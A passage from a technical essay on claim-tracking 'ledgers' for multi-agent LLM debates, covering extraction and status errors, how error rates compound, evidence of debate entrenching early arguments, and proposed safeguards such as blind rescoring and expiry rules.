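Sometimes the extraction prompt causes the error. The prompt that *HEDGE* (2026) uses to extract facts from a debate includes an instruction to remove "uncertainty markers", so a model that follows it would turn the six-minute estimate into a plain fact. Comparing the entry with the exact wording stored in the ledger would reveal such changes.

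False closure can do more harm than having no filter. The filter that Khan and colleagues used against false facts could also mark an older, conflicting fact as no longer valid. It did this 123 times on 122 questions, sometimes to true facts. The filter lowered the average match with the correct answers by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Removing duplicates also has a drawback. In a controlled test by Yang and colleagues, repeating a claim three or five times didn't affect an agent's calculated position as long as the software removed duplicates. But when they used the software to reproduce how people's opinions had changed in real discussions, it did slightly better with the duplicates left in. Repetition may be informative, for instance by showing that several people share a concern, so the list of speakers in a merged entry is worth keeping.

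Agents can also ignore evidence in their prompts. When Khan and colleagues let their software consider more stored facts, the share of relevant evidence that reached the prompt rose from 30% to 76%, but the score for matching the correct answers stayed at about 0.15. They blame the format, because the agents received short, disconnected facts instead of the original dialogue. This is a good reason to show important entries in the speaker's own words.

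The model matters as well. Omni-Decision answered 81% of the questions correctly with GPT-5.2 as its planner, but only 15% with the much weaker Qwen3-Omni-30B. The weak planner mostly failed by giving up or answering too early, even though the ledger still listed open needs.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the software extracts 90% of the claims and gives 90% of those the right status. The share it tracks correctly is then

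$$0.9\times 0.9=0.81.$$

If the bridge agents have made 230 claims by round 23, the ledger is missing 23 of them and gives the wrong status to about 21 of the 207 it contains. Almost one claim in five is therefore missing or mislabelled, even though recording and labelling each seem fairly reliable.

The first figure may be realistic. Yang and colleagues tested their extractor on 100 short texts with one argument each. It found at least one claim in 97 of them and got the side of the issue right in 94 of those 97 (96.9%). A debate turn is harder because it can contain several claims, and judging whether a reply answers a claim is harder than telling which side it supports.

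Small status errors also build up if nobody corrects them. If the software has a 1% chance of wrongly closing an open entry in each round, the entry has about an 80% chance of still being open after 22 rounds ($0.99^{22}\approx 0.80$). Tests should therefore check each entry's status at the end of a discussion as well as after individual updates.

Even a correctly tracked claim may not get a reply. With 81% of open claims tracked correctly, if 80% of those reach a prompt and agents reply to 70% of the ones that do, about 45% of all open claims get a reply (0.81 × 0.8 × 0.7). Measuring each step separately shows which one to improve first.

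### Whether repetition entrenches early arguments

A ledger might also lead agents to overvalue early arguments. If they see the ambulance claim in every round, they may give it more weight because it is familiar, even if later arguments are better.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, give some reason for concern. They had models judge which of two answers was better, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. They tested two small models as single judges and in debates among three agents with different roles. The table shows how often the two verdicts were inconsistent, meaning that they did not favor the same answer.

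| Model | Answers | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Varied in quality | 12.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Similar in quality | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Varied in quality | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Similar in quality | 64.9% | 51.8% |

A second measure, the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, showed the same pattern, so debate was worse in six of eight comparisons. The exception is doubtful because the single judges' scores match those the paper reports for judges that gave no explanation. When Qwen3-30B-A3B explained its verdicts, it was inconsistent on only 41.3% of the similar pairs, a lower rate than the debate's.

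Feng and colleagues suggest that debates can end up "entrenching the first persuasive argument". In their example, the agents compared two answers about tektites, natural glass formed by meteorite impacts. The first agent wrongly said that no evidence linked tektites to the Chicxulub impact. The other two agreed without checking, and the group chose the worse answer.

This is an interpretation of individual transcripts. Feng and colleagues didn't vary which argument came first, and they suggest that confident but false statements and redundant text also contributed. The results don't show that a ledger entrenches arguments, but the example does show a weakness in using a ledger. Under the rules described earlier, the ledger would mark the false statement as conceded once the other agents agreed with it, and would remove it from the list of unanswered claims. Claims that agents accept without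 evidence therefore need checking too.

The proposed experiment can test the objection that a ledger entrenches false claims. The objection is probably right if the planted false claims influence more decisions with the ledger than with random excerpts. Planting the same claim in round 1 of some discussions and round 15 of others would show whether a claim has more influence when it is made early.

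Three safeguards could reduce the risk, though none has had a full test in a ledger.

In **blind rescoring**, a fresh model scores each claim together with its replies. It isn't shown who made the claim, when they made it, how often the agents have seen it, or its previous score. The nearest evidence comes from two other changes that Feng and colleagues tried. Panels of three models that judged independently were inconsistent 2% to 13% less often than their best member. Having a judge write its criteria once per question and use them for every comparison reduced inconsistency by 16%, so it makes sense to fix the scoring criteria before the discussion starts. But neither test involved rescoring a claim that agents had seen repeatedly.

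**Equal display of replies.** The software shows each claim with its strongest reply and gives both the same amount of space. This has the most support, which comes from Khan and colleagues, who compared showing both sides of a contradiction with showing only one. The benefit was less clear on a second set of 100 questions, based on Wikipedia articles. Accuracy improved on the 33 questions where a contradiction reached the agents, but there was no detectable improvement across all 100. Khan and colleagues tested conflicting facts rather than arguments and replies, and they didn't vary how much space each side got.

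**Expiry rules.** If agents have seen an entry three times and nobody has added anything new, the software moves it from their prompts to the judge's list. Omni-Decision similarly takes a need off the open list when repeated attempts fail to meet it, but Ma and colleagues didn't test that rule separately. The harm from Khan and colleagues' filter and the mixed results of memory masking are reasons for caution, so an expired entry should stay in the ledger with its status unchanged, and the software should show it to the agents again if someone offers new evidence.
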